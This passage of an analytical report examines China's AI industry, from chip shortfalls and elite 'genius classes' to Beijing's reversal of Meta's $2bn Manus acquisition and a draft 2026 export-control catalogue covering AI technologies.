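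The FT says Chinese AI chips remain at least two generations behind Nvidia's best, but Morgan Stanley's data show that in some respects they are ahead of the chips Nvidia is allowed to sell in China. This lends some support to the conclusion regulators reached in September 2025. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking circuits in layers, but its chip chief, He Tingbo, has said the technique won't be ready for AI processors until 2030. For now, Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, and it hopes its next clusters will be able to handle training. Larger clusters will put more strain on the connections between chips and require more chips, which Huawei is already short of.

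## Talent, start-ups and state control

Chinese AI companies have plenty of good engineers, even if they are short of chips. In her feature of 1 February 2026, *China's genius plan to win the AI race is already paying off*, Wu traces much of this talent to the genius classes in Chinese high schools, one of which she attended.

### The genius classes

About 100,000 high-scoring teenagers enter the classes each year, by the feature's estimate. Jacobs explains in *China is training geniuses to compete in math, science and AI*, a blog post about the feature, that schools coach these pupils for international competitions in maths, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. Most other pupils spend high school preparing for the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. A genius-class pupil who does well enough in competitions can skip the exam and secure a place at a top university before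 finishing school.

Most don't manage this. After years of concentrating on one subject, they have to spend their final year catching up on the other gaokao subjects, such as English and Chinese literature.

Wu interviewed several graduates who went into AI. Lou Tiancheng, reputed to be China's best programmer, co-founded the robotaxi company Pony.ai and is its chief technology officer. Dai Wenyuan won an international coding championship about 20 years ago, became a billionaire through his AI software company, and still coaches the competition team at his old university. Wang Zihan left DeepSeek in 2025 to do a doctorate at Northwestern University in the US. The strongest pupils increasingly choose computer science, and many of the classes now have "AI" in their names.

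Wu's case is less typical. She preferred reading and writing fiction, and took her place under pressure. She won a chemistry prize and got into university without taking the gaokao, then chose journalism, the only one in her class to turn down a science degree. She writes that about a third of the 50 students in her year's class now hold senior positions at technology-related companies in China and the US. Most of the others also did well, in finance, healthcare and academia.

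### Selection or training?

The feature's title implies that the classes have helped to produce China's AI success. The graduates' careers can't show this, because the schools chose these pupils for their ability, and many would probably have done well anywhere.

Selection also starts early. Qian describes the process in Hangzhou, a centre of China's AI industry, in *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. About 95,000 pupils there sit the high school entrance exam each year. The top school admits fewer than 300 of them on their results, and roughly 300 more pupils by other routes, including special exams for science talent from nearby counties. Pupils enter the school's competition streams only after they are admitted.

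The system is also large enough that its graduates would include some famous founders by chance. If 100,000 pupils a year had entered the classes for 20 years, there would be two million graduates. The intake may well have been smaller in the past, but even a fraction of that number would include some founders.

The figure for Wu's classmates is better evidence than the famous names because it covers a whole class, including people who aren't well known. But there is no comparison group, and a third of equally able students from ordinary classes might have done as well, especially since Wu's generation started work while China's technology industry was growing fast.

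A fairer test would compare pupils who narrowly got into the classes with pupils who narrowly missed out. Both groups would have started with almost the same ability, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the classes. Jacobs's account of the feature mentions no such comparison.

The graduates give the classes some credit. Lou says they encouraged him to teach himself, which helped with problems that even his teachers couldn't solve. Wang says the pressure made him feel he could take on any challenge. People who succeeded are likely to think well of their training, and those who did badly after the same training are seldom asked about it. Still, years of intensive programming practice very likely make people better programmers.

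The classes may also matter because they lead to elite universities. Qian cites a 2021 study which found that students at China's elite universities improved a great deal in critical thinking and academic skills over four years, while the average science student elsewhere gained almost nothing or got worse. Because the study measured improvement, the elite students' head start can't fully explain the difference. If the study is right, the main benefit of a competition medal could be the university place that comes with it.

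There is a decent case that the classes steer able teenagers into computer science and help them progress faster, but there is little evidence that China's AI industry would be much weaker without the classes.

"Winning the AI race" also requires the graduates to work in China, and many don't. Wang told Wu he wasn't sure whether he would go back. Qian cites a count by the Paulson Institute, an American think-tank, which found that by 2022 people with Chinese undergraduate degrees made up 38 per cent of the AI researchers at US institutions, slightly more than those with American ones. Two older pupils from Qian's schools later co-founded the American AI companies xAI and Pika.

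### Dropouts and closures

Qian does not mention Wu's feature and accepts that the Chinese system can keep producing top AI researchers. The article is about the pupils who fall out of it.

At Qian's middle school, more than 100 of the 650 pupils in the year passed the first selection for the coding team, and about 15 were left two years later. At high school, at least 400 pupils entered the competition streams, fewer than 30 could expect to reach the national stage and fewer than five made a national team. Training began at one day a week and could grow to whole months. Some of the best pupils suffered most, because they stayed in the competition longest before losing and had by then missed so much ordinary schooling that catching up for the gaokao was almost impossible.

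Some of them became ill. In 2018 Qian, who was burnt out from preparing for two sets of exams, was waiting at a psychiatric clinic when a schoolmate's name was called. The boy was on the school's Olympiad team, and teachers had described him as a future national champion. Qian also cites research showing that suicide rates among Chinese children and teenagers rose in the 2010s, even as the overall rate fell. Those figures cover all young people, so they don't measure the effect of competition training. The personal stories come from a few very selective schools in one city, but they are first-hand and describe people whom a feature about successful graduates would probably miss.

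The authorities have started to close a programme for younger children. The "Yau classes", named after the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau, admitted about 3,000 pupils a year, from the age of 12, at more than 50 leading schools. The best could go straight into a special mathematics programme at Tsinghua University. In April 2026 parents in Beijing learned that the classes there would stop admitting pupils, according to Caixin's *China Phases Out Elite Math Programs in Push for Educational Equality* (2026).

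An AI-generated digest that Caixin publishes with the article attributes the closures to education ministry rules against selecting pupils during the nine years of compulsory schooling. It says schools in Shenzhen and Shenyang had ended their Yau classes in 2025, while one Beijing school might keep something similar under another name. Officials also worried that competition for places had revived the private tutoring they had been trying to suppress since 2021.

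High school comes after compulsory education, so these rules don't apply to the genius classes, but the rules may change who gets in. Once schools stop providing early training, children whose parents can pay for private coaching could have a bigger advantage.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

The Chinese government has also tried to keep hold of the companies that such engineers start. The best-known case is Manus, a Beijing start-up that makes AI agents, programs that can carry out research, coding and other long tasks with little human help.

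Manus moved to Singapore in mid-2025 after a large investment from the American venture capital firm Benchmark. Some Chinese online media called Manus's developers "defectors", according to the Financial Times' *Beijing's blunt message to its tech sector*. On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta in a deal worth more than $2bn. Meta said the start-up would close its operations in China. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities quickly promised a review, on the grounds that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

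In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, called the co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing. Officials asked them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave the country, according to the FT report that Bloomberg summarised.

Wu and Hannah Murphy reported in April that China's National Security Commission, a body led by Xi Jinping, had described the deal as a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base. This assessment, made shortly after the deal was announced, prompted a review by several agencies covering export controls, foreign investment rules and competition law. Beijing seemed particularly keen to stop other founders from taking the same route through Singapore to an American buyer, according to *Beijing's auto bash and Coupang under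 scrutiny*, a Financial Times newsletter summarising the story.

The claim about the commission relies on two people who, according to OODA Loop's *Inside China's probe of Meta's 'conspiratorial' $2bn Manus deal*, "later learned of the outcome". They apparently weren't involved in the assessment, so they could have its wording wrong even if they are right about its conclusion. The commission's reports usually go straight to senior Communist Party leaders, and outsiders have little chance of checking them.

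Soon afterwards, on 27 April, the NDRC office that reviews foreign investments on security grounds prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Zhou (2026) says in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under review rules that took effect in 2021. The order makes it much more believable that senior officials saw the sale as a threat, as Wu and Murphy had reported. It doesn't confirm the word "conspiratorial" or the commission's part in the decision.

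The authorities said little in public about their reasons. The FT described the announcement as a "brusque one-line statement".

The order was also legally unusual, because the buyer was American and the company that ran Manus was registered in Singapore. According to an analysis published by Chambers, a legal publisher, the transaction on its face took place outside China, and the order prohibited the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project". That wording may have been meant to cover people and technology that came from China, wherever the company was registered.

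Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", but it followed China's order to reverse it. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It said it had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" and warned that some users might lose their data, as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports.

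On 8 October Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, said it had raised more than $500m in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital that included Tencent. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), a Reuters story whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars, cites an earlier report in The Information that the start-up's annualised revenue had grown from $100m at the time of the sale to about $500m by June. Manus was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong stock market listing, though not before 2027.

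After the ban, the FT predicted that foreigners would invest less in Chinese technology start-ups. Wu was an early investor in companies for a decade. Such investors make most of their money when a company is sold or listed, and the ban made one kind of sale much riskier. The new funding for Manus doesn't disprove the prediction, because the investors named in the Reuters report are mostly firms with deep roots in China, and few start-ups can match Manus's fivefold revenue growth in about half a year.

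### Stopping the next sale

The Manus order came four months after the deal, when Meta already owned the company. By July 2026, Beijing was looking for ways to step in earlier. Wu and Ryan McMorrow reported that month on its consultations with leading AI and chip companies. The commerce ministry led the talks.

*China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*, a Reuters summary in The Standard, says the FT story cited two people involved in the discussions. These sources were therefore closer to events than those who had described the security commission's view of Manus. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story, but earlier that month it had reported on meetings about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The ministry and the companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei, didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

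The FT said the new restrictions might go into China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26.

The July proposals and the October draft differ a good deal:

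| Under discussion in July, according to the FT | In the October draft |
|---|---|
| Limiting foreign users' downloads of models' parameters, also called weights | Companies that release AI technology as open source get an automatic licence |
| Stopping foreign chipmakers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs | Companies that have their chips made abroad get an automatic licence |
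| Limiting transfers of key data for training models overseas | Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad get an automatic licence |
| Restricting foreign acquisitions of strategic technology such as AI agents | The 23 AI technologies include some related to agents |

The licence terms come from 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry statement on the Chinese news site Phoenix. The ministry says companies with an automatic licence will be able to export almost as soon as they file the paperwork. It also plans to leave out technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, adds that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreign customers' online access to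 a model through a programming interface.

Wu and McMorrow were right about the catalogue and about the interest in AI agents, but two of the toughest ideas they reported had almost disappeared by October. They had said that regulators were still weighing the industry's views, so this doesn't make the story wrong. The ministry has since confirmed that it listened to major companies before it published the draft. It didn't say what they had asked for, but companies that give away their models to win foreign users, or depend on foreign factories for their chips, had obvious reasons to object.

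The ministry's reasons for the draft differ from those in the FT story. It says the revision is routine, targets no particular country and follows international practice. For AI, it stresses safety. One listed technology uses AI to find weaknesses in software. Another uses it to write malicious code, which the ministry says could help attackers break into critical infrastructure or military systems.

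That explanation is reasonable for hacking tools, but less so for the rest of the list, which includes methods for making new types of solar panel and for producing polysilicon, the raw material of most panels, in very large plants. Protecting an industrial lead seems a likelier motive there, and may be part of the motive for AI too.

It isn't clear how the new catalogue would have affected Manus. The catalogue controls exports of technology, whereas the April order dealt with the sale of a company. But a start-up moving its engineers and code to Singapore would probably have to transfer technology out of China, and might need a licence to do so if that technology were on the list.

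No final version of the catalogue seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the meantime, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies.
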